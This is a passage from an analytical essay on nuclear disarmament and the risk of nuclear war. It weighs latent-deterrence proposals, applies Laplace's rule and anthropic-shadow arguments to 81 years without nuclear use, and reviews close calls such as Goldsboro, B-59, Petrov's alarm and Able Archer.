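Iraq then spent ten years trying to get a bomb by other means, mostly in secret. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it began a crash programme to build its first weapon by April 1991, but it lost the war in February. Historians still argue about whether the 1981 raid delayed an Iraqi bomb or turned a hesitant effort into a determined one. Fuhrmann credits the Gulf War and the very intrusive inspections that followed with stopping the programme, and there is less doubt about that. Despite the inspections, the Iraqi scientist Mahdi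 Obeidi had hidden centrifuge parts under a rose bush in his garden.

Iraq had to accept those inspectors because it had just lost a war. That makes it a poor model for a disarmed world, since nobody could impose the same terms on the United States, Russia or China.

Japan shows that a country's ability to build a bomb quickly need not cause a crisis. It has enrichment technology and tonnes of separated plutonium, and in 1999 the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that it could build a crude weapon within a year. Other estimates range from less than six months to two years. These estimates are for building a complete weapon, so Japan's breakout time must be shorter. Yet nobody talks of bombing its plants. IAEA inspectors have regular access to them, and few foreign governments think Japan is trying to build a bomb.

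Japan's restraint has conditions, though. Fuhrmann quotes an unnamed defence ministry official as saying that if a North Korean missile hit Japanese soil, even a non-nuclear one, "the process of building nuclear weapons will begin". American nuclear protection is one of the main reasons Japan has not begun. In a disarmed world, that protection would disappear along with the Russian, Chinese and North Korean weapons it is meant to offset. Japan might feel just as safe, or it might want to be able to build a bomb faster than its neighbours could.

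### Deterrence without weapons

Abolition would require permanent inspections, so it would be another way of managing the danger rather than ending it. The remaining dispute is whether it would be safer than keeping the weapons.

Jonathan Schell, an American writer who campaigned for disarmament, thought that the knowledge of how to build nuclear weapons would help keep a disarmed world disarmed. In *The Abolition* (1984), he proposed that countries destroy their weapons but stay ready, within agreed limits, to build new ones. A country that broke the agreement would gain nothing, he argued, because its rivals would soon rearm too. *Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents* (Ford, 2010) quotes his summary: "factory would deter factory, blueprint would deter blueprint, equation would deter equation". Ford, a former American official, traces the idea to the Acheson–Lilienthal report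 and its "strategic balance" of atomic plants.

Michael Mazarr's 1997 proposal for "virtual nuclear arsenals" would go less far. States would take their weapons apart, for example by removing warheads from missiles, but keep the parts and be able to reassemble a few dozen within days or weeks. This would make an accidental launch or a hasty response to a false alarm much less likely. Strictly speaking, the proposal is arms control rather than disarmament, because the warheads could still exist.

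Some abolitionists dislike both ideas. Harald Müller, whom Ford quotes, objects that virtual arsenals would keep people believing that nuclear war is possible at any time, and would leave behind institutions with an interest in preventing the last step to abolition. His point about institutions is fair, since an agency responsible for staying ready to rebuild the bomb would be unlikely to support its own closure.

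Schelling's 2009 objection, that a crisis would start a race to rearm and the winner could dictate terms, applies directly to Schell's plan. He added that a responsible government would expect such a race and hide some nuclear material in case it was needed. He thought this would be easy because enough plutonium for a bomb would fit in the freezing compartment of his refrigerator.

He also worried about plans like Mazarr's. An enemy has to hit the silo to disable a complete missile inside it. If the warhead is in a store some distance away, the enemy can hit the missile, the store or the road between them. Separating the parts would make an accident less likely but could make a surprise attack more tempting.

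### What would decide between them

Schell and Schelling agree that everyone would rearm if one country did. They disagree about whether the country that started first would gain anything. Suppose two disarmed countries can rebuild equally fast and one starts in secret. By the time its rival has caught up to its first bomb, the cheat's lead will be roughly

lead = weapons hidden beforehand + (weapons built each month × months before the rival noticed)

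If the cheat hid nothing and can build five weapons a month, a rival that notices after one month is five weapons behind, probably too few to destroy its thirty scattered and protected sites. If the rival takes six months to notice, it is thirty weapons behind and might lose every site. Schell's scheme therefore works only if cheating is detected quickly, any hidden stocks are small, and rearmament sites can survive an attack. Those sites would deter a first strike, as submarines do now.

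Iran's experience supports Schelling's doubt that the sites would survive. Conventional bombs wrecked most of its enrichment plants, so a country trying to stop a rival from rearming might not have to finish a nuclear weapon first. But the unaccounted-for uranium shows that an attacker can't be sure of destroying everything, and Schell was counting on that uncertainty.

The evidence on hidden stocks is less clear. A single bomb's worth of plutonium is easy to hide, as Schelling said, but a government would want guards for it and scientists who knew how to use it. He accepted that any of them might reveal it. Inspectors would also have more rights in a disarmed world than they have now, since no nuclear power would disarm without those rights in place. A few hidden bombs are therefore much more plausible than a few dozen.

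How governments would behave is harder to judge. *Freezer Burn, Part II* (Bollfrass, 2009) identifies a second assumption in Schelling's case, that nuclear weapons would be irresistible in a major crisis. Schelling himself lists wars in which the side with the bomb did not use it, which is some evidence against this assumption. But few of those wars threatened the nuclear power's survival, and building a bomb as a precaution is a much smaller step than using one.

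Fuhrmann's research helps only a little here. He sees some reason to think that latent states could deter one another in a disarmed world, but that they couldn't deter a quick invasion unless they were within days of having a bomb. But all his cases come from a world in which other countries had nuclear weapons, and many of the latent states had a nuclear-armed protector. In the theory chapter, he accepts that a disarmed world is nearly impossible to study with data.

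Before anyone disarmed, governments could test how long detection takes. A nuclear power could hide a known amount of bomb material on its own territory and let an international team look for it, with the access a disarmament treaty would allow. Schelling's objection would be much weaker if teams regularly found a few bombs' worth within weeks. But if they regularly missed enough for several dozen bombs, no sensible government should agree to give up all its weapons.

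A crisis can't be staged in the same way. Argentina and Brazil both developed enrichment in secret. They have inspected each other since 1991 without either racing for a bomb, but they were never close to war in that time. The case for Schell's system would be much stronger if two hostile latent states, with no nuclear-armed protector, came close to war and still let the inspectors stay. Iran kept inspectors away from its bombed sites when it expected another attack. The comparison is inexact because Iran's attackers already had nuclear weapons, but a disarmed country that feared attack would have the same reason to keep inspectors out.

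## What eighty-one years without nuclear war show about the risk

Weighing the dangers of abolition against those of deterrence requires some idea of how likely nuclear war is while the weapons exist. The obvious evidence is the record since August 1945. By August 2026, 81 years had passed without nuclear use in war.

If the annual risk of nuclear war had been a constant p, the chance of getting through 81 years without one would be (1 − p)^81. That is 92 percent for an annual risk of 0.1 percent, 44 percent for 1 percent, 8 percent for 3 percent and 0.02 percent for 10 percent. Anyone who thinks the risk has been 10 percent a year has to believe that the world avoided nuclear war when the chance of doing so was about one in 5,000. At 1 percent a year, 81 years without nuclear war would be unsurprising, since the chance is only slightly lower than that of a coin landing heads.

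The record of eighty-one years without nuclear war rules out a high annual risk but can't distinguish 1 percent from 0.1 percent. In *Time to Nuclear Armageddon* (2019), Graves checked published estimates against this record. The highest he found, 7 percent a year, would have made a nuclear war 99 percent likely in the 70 years after the first Soviet nuclear test.

### Laplace's rule

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a way to estimate the chance of something that has not happened yet. Suppose that at the start every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The chance of n quiet years, averaged over all those values, is the integral of (1 − p)^n from 0 to 1, which is 1/(n + 1). The chance of n + 1 quiet years is 1/(n + 2) in the same way. Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that another quiet year follows the first n, which is (n + 1)/(n + 2). What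 remains is the risk:

chance of nuclear war in the next year = 1 / (n + 2)

After 81 years without nuclear war, the estimated annual risk is 1/83, or about 1.2 percent. For an upper limit, statisticians often use the annual risk that would give only a 5 percent chance of going that long without a war. Solving (1 − p)^81 = 0.05 gives about 3.6 percent.

Both figures depend a little on when the count begins. Until August 1949 nobody could retaliate against the United States with nuclear weapons, so the first four years are no evidence about deterrence between nuclear powers. Starting in 1949 leaves 77 years without nuclear war, which gives an estimate of 1.3 percent and a limit of 3.8 percent. Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, starts in 1955, when he considers that both sides had large arsenals, which gives 1.4 and 4.1 percent. Counting the bombing of Japan changes the estimate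 more. With one year of nuclear use in 82, Laplace's rule gives 2/84, or 2.4 percent.

Neither a single nuclear strike in a regional war nor a full exchange between Russia and the United States has happened since 1945. Laplace's rule therefore gives both the same annual probability, 1.2 percent, although the full exchange must be less likely.

### How much depends on the starting belief

Laplace's starting assumption is also strange, because it gives even odds that the annual risk is above 50 percent. An alternative is to start by giving equal weight to each tenfold range between 0.001 and 10 percent, so that a risk between 0.01 and 0.1 percent is as likely as one between 1 and 10 percent. After the same 81 years, this gives an estimate of about 0.2 percent, a sixth of Laplace's.

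Suppose two people agree that the annual risk of nuclear war is either 1 percent or 0.1 percent. Eighty-one years without nuclear war would be 92 percent likely at the lower figure and 44 percent likely at the higher, so the record favours the lower by about two to one. A believer in deterrence who started with odds of nine to one on 0.1 percent should now be about 95 percent sure of it. A critic who started with odds of nine to one on 1 percent should still be about 81 percent sure of that. Both have moved toward the lower figure, but they still disagree. It would take about 330 years without nuclear war, counted from 1945, to favour the lower figure by twenty to one.

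### Risk that varies from year to year

All these calculations assume a constant risk, which nobody seriously believes. Hellman thinks the worst month of the Cuban missile crisis probably accounted for more than a tenth of the total risk between 1955 and 2021.

When annual risks are small, the chance of avoiding nuclear war depends almost entirely on their sum, and hardly at all on how they are spread across the years. Suppose the risk was one in three in 1962 and 0.1 percent in each of the other 80 years. The chance of 81 years without nuclear war is then 62 percent, higher than with a constant annual risk of 1 percent. The average risk is about 0.5 percent a year, which overstates the risk in an ordinary year fivefold and would greatly understate it in another crisis like that of October 1962.

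Hellman treats the risk as constant because nobody knows when the next bad period will come. That is reasonable for a forecast over several decades if crises remain about as frequent and as dangerous as before. Graves doubts that the risk is constant or falling, since more states now have nuclear weapons. Locks, safer warheads and the hotline tend to lower the risk. The absence of nuclear war in 1958, when bombers carried weapons that Sandia's engineers did not trust, is evidence about a different system from today's.

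### Whether survivors can trust the record

There is a more basic doubt about the quiet record. If nuclear war killed everyone, then anybody who looked back would see unbroken peace, however high the risk had been. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, worked out this effect for disasters such as supervolcanic eruptions. Let P be the chance that the disaster struck in some past period, and Q the chance that humanity survives it. Given that people still exist, the chance that the disaster is in their past is

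PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

With P at 0.5 and Q at 0.1, this comes to 1/11, so the true chance is 5.5 times what survivors would estimate from their history. If Q is zero, no survivors have such a disaster in their past, and Ćirković and colleagues conclude that they should have no confidence in any estimate based on that history. They wrote mainly about natural dangers, and thought the distant past could reveal little about man-made ones.

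Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that this leaves out half the evidence, because surviving for a long time is itself a sign that the risk was low. People who find one eruption in 11 periods might wonder whether the chance per period is 1/11 or 1/2. If each eruption is 90 percent likely to kill everyone, the probability of life lasting all 11 periods is 39 percent when the chance is 1/11, but only 0.14 percent when it is 1/2. Once the survivors take this into account, the correction disappears and the frequency they observe is a fair estimate.

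Thomas also imagines a Martian who studies the Earth and would have existed whatever happened there. She can treat the Earth's long survival as evidence of low risk. A human with the same facts has no reason to conclude otherwise, since learning "I am the human and not the Martian" provides no information about the risk from volcanoes.

*Against Anthropic Shadow* (2022) makes a similar case with two guns, one that fires 999 times in 1,000 and one that fires once in 1,000. A player picks one at random, pulls the trigger and survives. Surviving is evidence that the player picked the safer gun, so it is better to keep it for a second round. From the start, a player who plans to keep the same gun has about an even chance of surviving both rounds, while one who plans to swap has about one in 1,000. The essay concedes that the original argument can work if there are many inhabited planets and we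 compare ourselves only with observers at the same stage of history, but it finds no good reason for so narrow a comparison.

The critics seem right, and their most persuasive point is the gun example, in which ignoring survival gets people killed. But even if the original argument is right, it should matter little for most nuclear wars, because those would leave survivors who knew what had happened.

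Reed, in *Nuclear Fine-Tuning and the Illusion of Teleology*, applies the argument to nuclear war by supposing that many versions of the Earth exist. People are then more likely to find themselves in a version without a war, because more people are alive there. The online version, *Nuclear Fine-Tuning*, weights each history by its population. If X is the chance of at least one war and s is the share of people left after it, the chance that a randomly chosen person sees no war is

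(1 − X) / (1 − X + sX)

Reed assumes that a war would kill 95 percent of humanity, so s is 0.05. The table applies the formula to 81 years and also includes the case of a war that kills 10 percent, or about 800 million people today.

| Constant annual risk | Chance of 81 quiet years, no correction | Chance that a random person sees them, if war kills 10% | The same, if war kills 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
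| 0.1% | 92% | 93% | 99.6% |
| 1% | 44% | 47% | 94% |
| 3% | 8% | 9% | 65% |
| 10% | 0.02% | 0.02% | 0.4% |

The correction barely matters for a war that nine in ten people survive, but it does matter for Reed's much deadlier war. In that case, a risk of 3 percent a year would easily fit the record, though 10 percent would still be hard to believe.

Survivorship bias also can't explain the absence of small nuclear wars, because people would have survived to know about them. If the risk of nuclear war had been very high, some wars would probably have stopped after a few weapons, but there have been no such wars. *Nuclear weapons*, a profile by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, puts the chance of a nuclear war in the next century at 20 to 50 percent, but the chance of one that destroys humanity's future at around 0.01 percent. On those figures, at most about one nuclear war in 2,000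 would do so.

### Estimates that use more than the quiet record

To estimate the risk more precisely than "probably below 4 percent", researchers need evidence beyond the number of years without nuclear war. Hellman, an engineer who helped invent public-key cryptography, looks at how close the world came to nuclear war in some of those years. He compares each year to a coin toss in which heads means nuclear war. A long run of tails is less reassuring if the coin sometimes teetered on its edge before falling.

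Engineers use this approach on machines that have not failed yet. Before July 2000 the Concorde airliner had never had a fatal crash, but its tyres burst at least ten times as often as those of ordinary airliners, and more than a tenth of the bursts punctured a fuel tank. The fatal crash began with a burst tyre and a punctured tank, followed by a fire. Anyone who had studied the earlier bursts and punctures could have seen that the lack of fatal crashes was misleading.

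For nuclear war, the simplest version of the chain is

annual risk = major crises per year × chance that a crisis becomes a nuclear war

In 2008 Hellman used a longer chain of steps that began with the events that might start a crisis, and put the chance of the last step between 1 and 50 percent. Graves lists the result as 0.02 to 0.5 percent a year. Hellman has since merged the early steps, because each extra guess is another chance of error. He also no longer chooses low numbers, as he once did to avoid sounding alarmist.

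His present estimate is about 1 percent a year, with a range of roughly 0.3 to 3 percent, and it rests on a rougher argument. He picks 1 percent as a value between 10 percent, which he rejects because the world has gone so long without a nuclear war, and 0.1 percent, which would mean the world could carry on like this for about 1,000 years. Crises like the Cuban one have occurred at a rate of one in 66 years, so he would expect fifteen in that time, and he thinks at least one would probably end in nuclear war. His estimate is for a major nuclear war, though he uses that term interchangeably with "nuclear war" of any kind.

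Graves counts two serious crises, in 1962 and 1983, and estimates an average gap of 57 years between such crises. He estimates that each has, on average, about a 44 percent chance of causing a nuclear war and a nuclear winter. Together, these averages imply a risk of about 0.8 percent a year, or 27 percent over 40 years. Graves reports 11 percent over 40 years, so his headline figure is hard to rely on.

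Pooling other people's estimates is another approach. In Rethink Priorities' *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia?* (2019), the researcher Luisa Rodriguez reached 1.1 percent a year for any nuclear war and 0.38 percent for one between those two countries. The first figure matches the average of four numbers:

- 1.4 percent, from one wartime use in 74 years
- 2.2 percent, from a 2005 survey of experts about any nuclear attack
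- 0.39 percent, from a 2008 survey about wars that kill at least a million people
- 0.40 percent, from forecasters asked about an attack by a state that kills at least one person

Rodriguez warns against relying on the first of these, since Japan could not retaliate in 1945.

The American-Russian figure is the average of 0.9, 0.24 and 0.01 percent, so it mostly reflects the largest of the three. That estimate covers only accidental war and has a 90 percent interval from 0.02 to 7 percent. A geometric mean, which treats a factor of ten equally in either direction, would have given 0.13 percent. Rodriguez calls the results "deceptively precise", which seems fair.

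*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey of experts, by the Forecasting Research Institute and the Open Nuclear Network. Respondents estimated the probability that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period by 2045. The median estimate was 5 percent among 110 nuclear experts and 1 percent among 41 superforecasters, people with an unusually accurate record in forecasting contests. Spread over about 21 years, these come to roughly 0.25 and 0.05 percent a year.

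The participants typically spent nine hours on two questionnaires, but nobody knows whether that effort made their forecasts accurate. Most of the evidence for superforecasters' skill comes from questions that resolve within six months. Williams and colleagues also had few participants from East Asia, Eastern Europe or the Middle East.

The answers also show that experts think the risk is far from constant. The median participant thought a violent conflict between Russia and NATO would triple the chance of catastrophe. The median expert thought six practical measures would together halve it. One was a secure crisis network for all nuclear-armed states, but the median expert gave it only a 15 percent chance of being adopted.

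### Why the estimates differ

The main estimates look less contradictory when listed beside the outcomes. The table also includes *Russia-Ukraine Conflict*, a set of forecasts for 2022, and a forecasting tournament from the same year on risks to humanity.

| Estimate | Outcome | Annual risk |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule, 81 quiet years | Any use in war | 1.2% |
| Rethink Priorities | Any nuclear war | 1.1% |
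| Hellman | Major nuclear war | About 1% |
| 2022 tournament, superforecasters | More than 1,000 deaths | 0.54% |
| Rethink Priorities | War between the US and Russia | 0.38% |
| *Russia-Ukraine Conflict* | Full-scale nuclear war beginning in 2022 | 0.35% |
| Williams and colleagues, experts | More than 10 million deaths | 0.25% |
| 2022 tournament, superforecasters | At least a tenth of humanity killed | 0.06% |
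| Williams and colleagues, superforecasters | More than 10 million deaths | 0.05% |

The tournament is the best evidence that the choice of outcome matters. Its superforecasters gave a probability about ten times higher for 1,000 deaths than for the death of a tenth of humanity. Two estimates can therefore differ by a factor of ten because they measure different outcomes, even if the forecasters agree about the risk.

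Forecasters still disagree, though. The superforecasters of 2022 gave a nuclear disaster that kills a tenth of humanity about the same annual risk as those of 2024 gave one that kills 10 million people, although the larger disaster should be much less likely. In March 2022, eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying within a month from a Russian nuclear weapon exploding over London. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that their answers ranged from 0.02 percent to 0.000000005 percent, a four-million-fold difference.

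Vinton Cerf, one of the designers of the internet, prefers to do without numerical estimates of the risk. In a debate with his friend Hellman (Hellman and Cerf (2021), in *An existential discussion*), he argues that people can twist figures to suit any conclusion, and that any risk of a global nuclear exchange is unacceptable. He is right that people can twist figures, but calling any risk unacceptable doesn't help anyone choose, because abolition carries some risk of nuclear war too.

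Much of the remaining gap comes from the last step in Hellman's chain, the chance that a major crisis becomes a nuclear war. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war in 1962 at between one in three and one in two. With one such crisis in 66 years, that gives an annual risk of 0.5 to 0.8 percent, so Hellman needs added risk from smaller crises and accidents to reach 1 percent. Kennedy's adviser McGeorge Bundy put the chance of a nuclear exchange at one in 100, which gives an annual risk of 0.015 percent. If Bundy was right, Hellman's reason for rejecting an annual risk of 0.1 percent fails, because even fifteen Cuban crises would have only a 14 percent chance of causing a nuclear war.

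## Close calls: evidence of luck or of control

Kennedy's and Bundy's estimates of the danger in October 1962 differ by a factor of more than thirty, and we can't determine which was more accurate by counting the years without nuclear war. We may learn more from close calls, which are accidents, false alarms and crises that could have led to nuclear use and did not. But people who know these incidents well disagree about whether safeguards or chance prevented a war.

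### How an incident becomes a war

*A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) sorts the ways a nuclear war could start into 14 scenarios. In six of them, a government feels gravely threatened and strikes first, knowing that nobody has used nuclear weapons against it. The threat comes from a war it is fighting, a war it is supporting, or a crisis without a war. In each case, governments may escalate on purpose or lose control of events.

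In the other eight scenarios, a government wrongly believes that a nuclear attack has begun and fires in what it thinks is retaliation. Four of these start with a real explosion, such as an accident or a terrorist bomb, that the government blames on a rival. The other four start with a false alarm, caused by a military exercise, a harmless event such as a research rocket, an operator's mistake or a faulty part. The total is

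nuclear wars per year = (threats per year × chance that a threat leads to a first strike) + (false beliefs per year × chance that a false belief leads to a launch)

Researchers can roughly estimate from history how often threats and false alarms occur. The chances of escalation are much harder to estimate. Of the 60 incidents Baum and colleagues list, only the bombing of Japan involved a nuclear attack, and experts disagree about how close the others came. Baum and colleagues therefore gave no total probability, because they thought it would take too much guesswork. They add that a crisis raises every term in the formula at once, including leaders' readiness to act on a threat or an alarm.

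### Goldsboro, January 1961

Two hydrogen bombs fell at Goldsboro when the aircraft carrying them broke up. The breakup pulled the safety pins out of one bomb and started its firing sequence, but its arming switch was set to "safe" and did not fail. In a document quoted by the Nuclear Secrecy Blog (2013), a government weapons expert later wrote that "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had prevented a catastrophe.

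The second bomb fell without a working parachute, so its timer never switched on the battery the bomb needed to explode. According to Sandia's analysis, published by the National Security Archive, the impact turned the bomb's arming switch to "armed" but also broke the switch's contacts. Robert McNamara said afterwards that the country had avoided a nuclear explosion "by the slightest margin of chance".

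The switch in the first bomb worked as its designers intended, but by then little else was protecting North Carolina, and the same kind of switch had failed in other incidents. An explosion would have been a national disaster but probably would not have started a war. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, thinks that most accidental explosions would not have led to nuclear escalation.

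### The submarine B-59, October 1962

During the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet Union sent four diesel submarines towards Cuba, each with one nuclear torpedo. On 27 October American destroyers found one of them, B-59, and dropped practice depth charges to signal that it should surface. The submarine had been out of contact with Moscow for two days, and its officers did not know whether war had begun.

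There are two main versions of what happened next. In *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (Mozgovoi 2002), Vadim Orlov, who headed the radio intercept team on board, says that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, talked of sinking the Americans even if it meant dying. Savitsky then consulted two other officers, one of them Vasily Arkhipov, and decided to surface. In an interview fifty years after the crisis, Ryurik Ketov, who commanded one of the other submarines, said the dangerous moment came after B-59 had surfaced. By his account, American aircraft were flying low overhead, firing cannon and using searchlights, and Savitsky thought he was under attack. He ordered a dive and called for the nuclear torpedo, but a signals officer was blocking the narrow stairway with his equipment. Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signalling, called Savitsky back and calmed him down, and the order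 never reached the torpedo officer.

The National Security Archive notes that none of the men who described this order had witnessed the exchange between Savitsky and Arkhipov. Arkhipov himself spoke about B-59 in public only once, in 1997, and avoided saying whether Savitsky had wanted to use the torpedo. The well-known story that three officers voted and Arkhipov vetoed the launch is therefore doubtful. According to Baum and colleagues, B-59's communications officer later said the crew were never close to firing the torpedo on purpose. It is also unclear whether they were allowed to fire it without an order from Moscow.

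Even in the mildest version of events, very little prevented the crew from firing a nuclear torpedo. Soviet weapons did not yet have locks, and the navy gave its crews custody of their nuclear torpedoes at sea. The main safeguard was the judgment of tired men who could not contact their command. Arkhipov was the brigade's chief of staff and could be aboard only one of its four submarines.

### The NORAD alarm, November 1979

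On 9 November 1979 the screens at NORAD, the American and Canadian air defence command, showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Software for simulating an attack had somehow got into the live warning display. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape, but NORAD's commander later admitted that his staff could not reproduce the fault, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012).

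Harold Brown, the defence secretary, explained the alarm to President Carter in a secret memo (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979, *NORAD False Alarm*). NORAD's display showed more than 200 missiles coming from submarines, but the radars and satellites, which also reported directly to other command centres, showed none. Officers there noticed the mismatch within a minute. An American alarm can pass through three conferences, and the president joins only the last. This one reached the second, which dismissed it less than six minutes after it began. According to the memo, no nuclear forces went on higher alert. Ten fighters took off, and so did the president's emergency command aircraft, without him on board.

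Other accounts are more alarming. Kimball (2019) writes that American bombers and missiles went on full alert. Robert Gates, later head of the CIA, wrote that Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was a minute away from telephoning the president when he learned that the alarm was false. The Archive dates this episode to November 1979, but Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980, when another false alarm led bomber crews to start their engines. Some of these accounts may mix up the two nights. Brown had a reason to reassure the president, but his is the most detailed record from the time, and the independent sensors seem to have worked.

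### Petrov's alarm, September 1983

On the night of 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites reported several missiles launched from the United States. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had set off the alarm. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it false and telephoned the higher command centre to say so. In the popular version of the story, his decision prevented a nuclear war.

The Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2022) praises Petrov but disputes that story. At least three command centres stood between him and the political leaders, and the project is confident that one of them would have recognised the mistake. The Soviet Union also did not plan to launch on a warning alone. In peacetime its forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order. If the leaders had believed the warning, they would first have sent a preliminary command to make a launch possible, then waited for nuclear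 explosions on Soviet soil, which would not have come because the warning was false.

This greatly weakens the claim that one man saved the world, but it doesn't mean the alarm was harmless. Chatham House stresses that a preliminary command could have made the forces ready for a launch order, and relations with Washington were very bad that autumn. The account of Soviet procedures also rests mostly on memoirs and interviews. It may not describe Russia today, because Russian doctrine since 2020 has allowed nuclear use after reliable data about incoming missiles. Podvig suspects the wording is partly meant to keep attackers uncertain.

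### Able Archer, November 1983

Six weeks later, NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. Soviet intelligence watched for signs that the exercise was cover for a real attack. According to Baum and colleagues, Soviet leaders moved to a bunker and some nuclear bombers went on runway alert. Leonard Perroots, an American air force intelligence chief in Europe, noticed unusual Soviet activity and advised against raising the American alert level in response. His advice probably helped, since alerts on both sides could have confirmed each side's fears.

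Historians disagree most about the Able Archer exercise. A secret American review in 1990 concluded that relations might have been on a hair trigger, while the historian Simon Miles, who has worked in Eastern European archives, argues that there was no real war scare over the exercise. There is no good evidence that Soviet leaders considered striking first, and Podvig writes that they had neither a plan nor the means to disarm the United States. Able Archer hardly counts as a close call unless Soviet leaders were badly frightened, and in that case their own caution was the main safeguard.

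### Luck or control

The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) that organisations can't make systems as complicated as those controlling nuclear weapons reliably safe, because parts interact in ways nobody planned and safeguards that look independent can fail together. On 28 October 1962, for example, radar operators in New Jersey reported that a missile was about to hit Florida, and learned the report was false when nothing exploded. They had seen a satellite while a test tape simulating an attack was running. The staff who should have warned them about the satellite had been reassigned because of the Cuban crisis, and the radars that could have checked the report were not operating.

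Sagan also thinks that officials learn too little because they blame a cheap part or a careless person. The 1979 alarm partly supports him. Brown told Carter that new rules for the test computer had made a repeat impossible. By the following June, NORAD's computers had produced three more false alarms, and the Pentagon blamed two of them on a 46-cent chip. But NORAD had learned something, since it did not launch its fighters in June.

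Benoît Pelopidas, a French political scientist, counts an outcome as luck when something other than the official controls prevented an explosion. The second Goldsboro bomb meets that test because the crash armed its switch and then broke it. The blocked stairway on B-59 does too, if Ketov's version is right. Pelopidas warns that governments that treat such cases as successes will trust their controls too much.

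Waltz thought that fear of nuclear war makes everyone who handles these weapons unusually careful, so errors get caught. Bruno Tertrais, a French strategist, reached a similar conclusion in 2017 after reviewing the incidents one by one. He argued that no episode since 1945 had come close to nuclear war, and that human prudence and effective safeguards are enough to explain this. He thought it would be odd to credit luck for the same result dozens of times.

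Tertrais has the better case on peacetime false alarms. In 1979 other sensors contradicted the computer's warning within a minute, and Petrov's superiors had several chances to stop a mistake. Sagan and Pelopidas are more convincing on crises, when people expect an attack and have less time to check. The submarine B-59 is the strongest example, because the men who controlled its nuclear torpedo thought the war might already have started.

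### The same incidents, two conclusions

Suppose each of the 59 incidents had the same independent chance of becoming a nuclear war. The list covers about 72 years, so there were roughly 0.8 incidents a year.

| Chance that each incident becomes a war | Chance that all 59 end without one | Annual risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 94% | 0.08% |
| 1% | 55% | 0.8% |
| 5% | 5% | 4% |
| 10% | 0.2% | 8% |

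Like the count of quiet years, the outcome makes the high figures unlikely but barely distinguishes 0.1 percent from 1 percent, so it gives neither Tertrais nor his opponents much reason to change their minds.

Sagan and Pelopidas's argument doesn't require every incident to have had a 5 or 10 percent chance of leading to war. If five incidents each had a 10 percent chance and the other 54 had none, the chance of getting through them all without war was 59 percent. The annual risk would still have averaged 0.7 percent. The argument therefore depends on how dangerous the worst few incidents were, and very little on the total number.

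### Incidents nobody has reported

Most known close calls involve the United States, which has released far more records than any other nuclear power. Of the 15 false alarms that Baum and colleagues list, ten are American, four Soviet or Russian, and one French. None is Chinese, Indian, Pakistani or Israeli. All three bomb accidents they list involved American weapons. Even the American entries have gaps. They found no accidents on foreign soil, although the Palomares accident happened in Spain, and they count the crash at Thule, in Greenland, as domestic.

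New cases still appear. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) first published the records of a false alarm on 3 October 1979, when a warning system reported a missile launched from a submarine off Oregon. Podvig calls the Soviet record "fragmentary and incomplete" but is fairly confident that the most serious incidents are known. That may be optimistic, since the submarine commanders kept the B-59 story quiet for more than thirty years.

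Much less is known about the newer nuclear powers. Pakistan reportedly moved nuclear weapons out of storage during the Kargil war of 1999, but its army chief, Pervez Musharraf, later wrote that the country's nuclear delivery system was not in operation. Israeli teams assembled makeshift nuclear weapons before the Six-Day War in 1967, apparently without specific orders. In 1973, by one account, Prime Minister Golda Meir authorised the assembly of 13 weapons, while a witness recalls her rejecting a proposal to demonstrate one. Knowledge of China's best-known crises, over Taiwan in the 1950s and the Soviet border in 1969, comes largely from foreign records of threats made against it. India's accidental launch of an unarmed cruise missile in March 2022 became publicly known because the missile landed in Pakistan.

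Finding more incidents would not automatically raise the estimated risk, because all of them ended without nuclear war. Laplace's rule, applied to 59 incidents, gives the next one a 1 in 61 chance of becoming a war, which implies an annual risk of about 1.3 percent. If the true number were 118, the chance per incident would fall to 1 in 120, but incidents would be twice as frequent, so the annual risk would be about 1.4 percent. The more serious problem is that the missing incidents come from different systems. We can't tell from American alarms how well India and Pakistan would handle one, because their missiles need only minutes to arrive and they have far less experience of false warnings.

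### The records that would help most

The Russian files on the submarine mission are still closed. They may not describe what happened on B-59, because the report that the commanders drafted for Moscow in December 1962 left it out. The captains' written orders would be more useful. If those orders allowed a captain to fire his nuclear torpedo when attacked, little more than Savitsky's self-control kept B-59 from using it. If they required a signal from Moscow, he would have had to break his orders to fire.

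The Soviet General Staff's logs for September and November 1983 would probably do more than any other single set of papers to settle whether the close calls are evidence of luck or of control. They should record how far up the chain of command Petrov's alarm went, whether anyone proposed a preliminary command, and what the leadership ordered during Able Archer. If the alarm stopped one level above Petrov and the November alerts were routine, two of the most famous close calls would be good evidence of control. If officers woke the political leaders in September, or prepared a preliminary command in November, Tertrais's claim that nothing came close would be very hard to defend.

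The Indian and Pakistani command logs from 1999 and 2002 would matter more for judging the risk today, because both states still have nuclear weapons and still quarrel over Kashmir. Neither state is likely to publish its logs soon.

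## Whether a risk can be managed for centuries

The long-run danger of nuclear war depends less on how high the annual risk is now than on whether it keeps falling. Two people could therefore agree on today's risk and still disagree about whether the world can keep nuclear weapons indefinitely.

If the risk of nuclear war is a constant 1 percent a year, the chance of avoiding one is 37 percent over 100 years and 5 percent over 300. If the risk is 0.1 percent a year, the chance over 300 years is 74 percent. For a 90 percent chance of avoiding war for 300 years, the risk would have to average about 0.035 percent a year. Any constant risk, however small, makes a war practically certain if states keep the weapons long enough.

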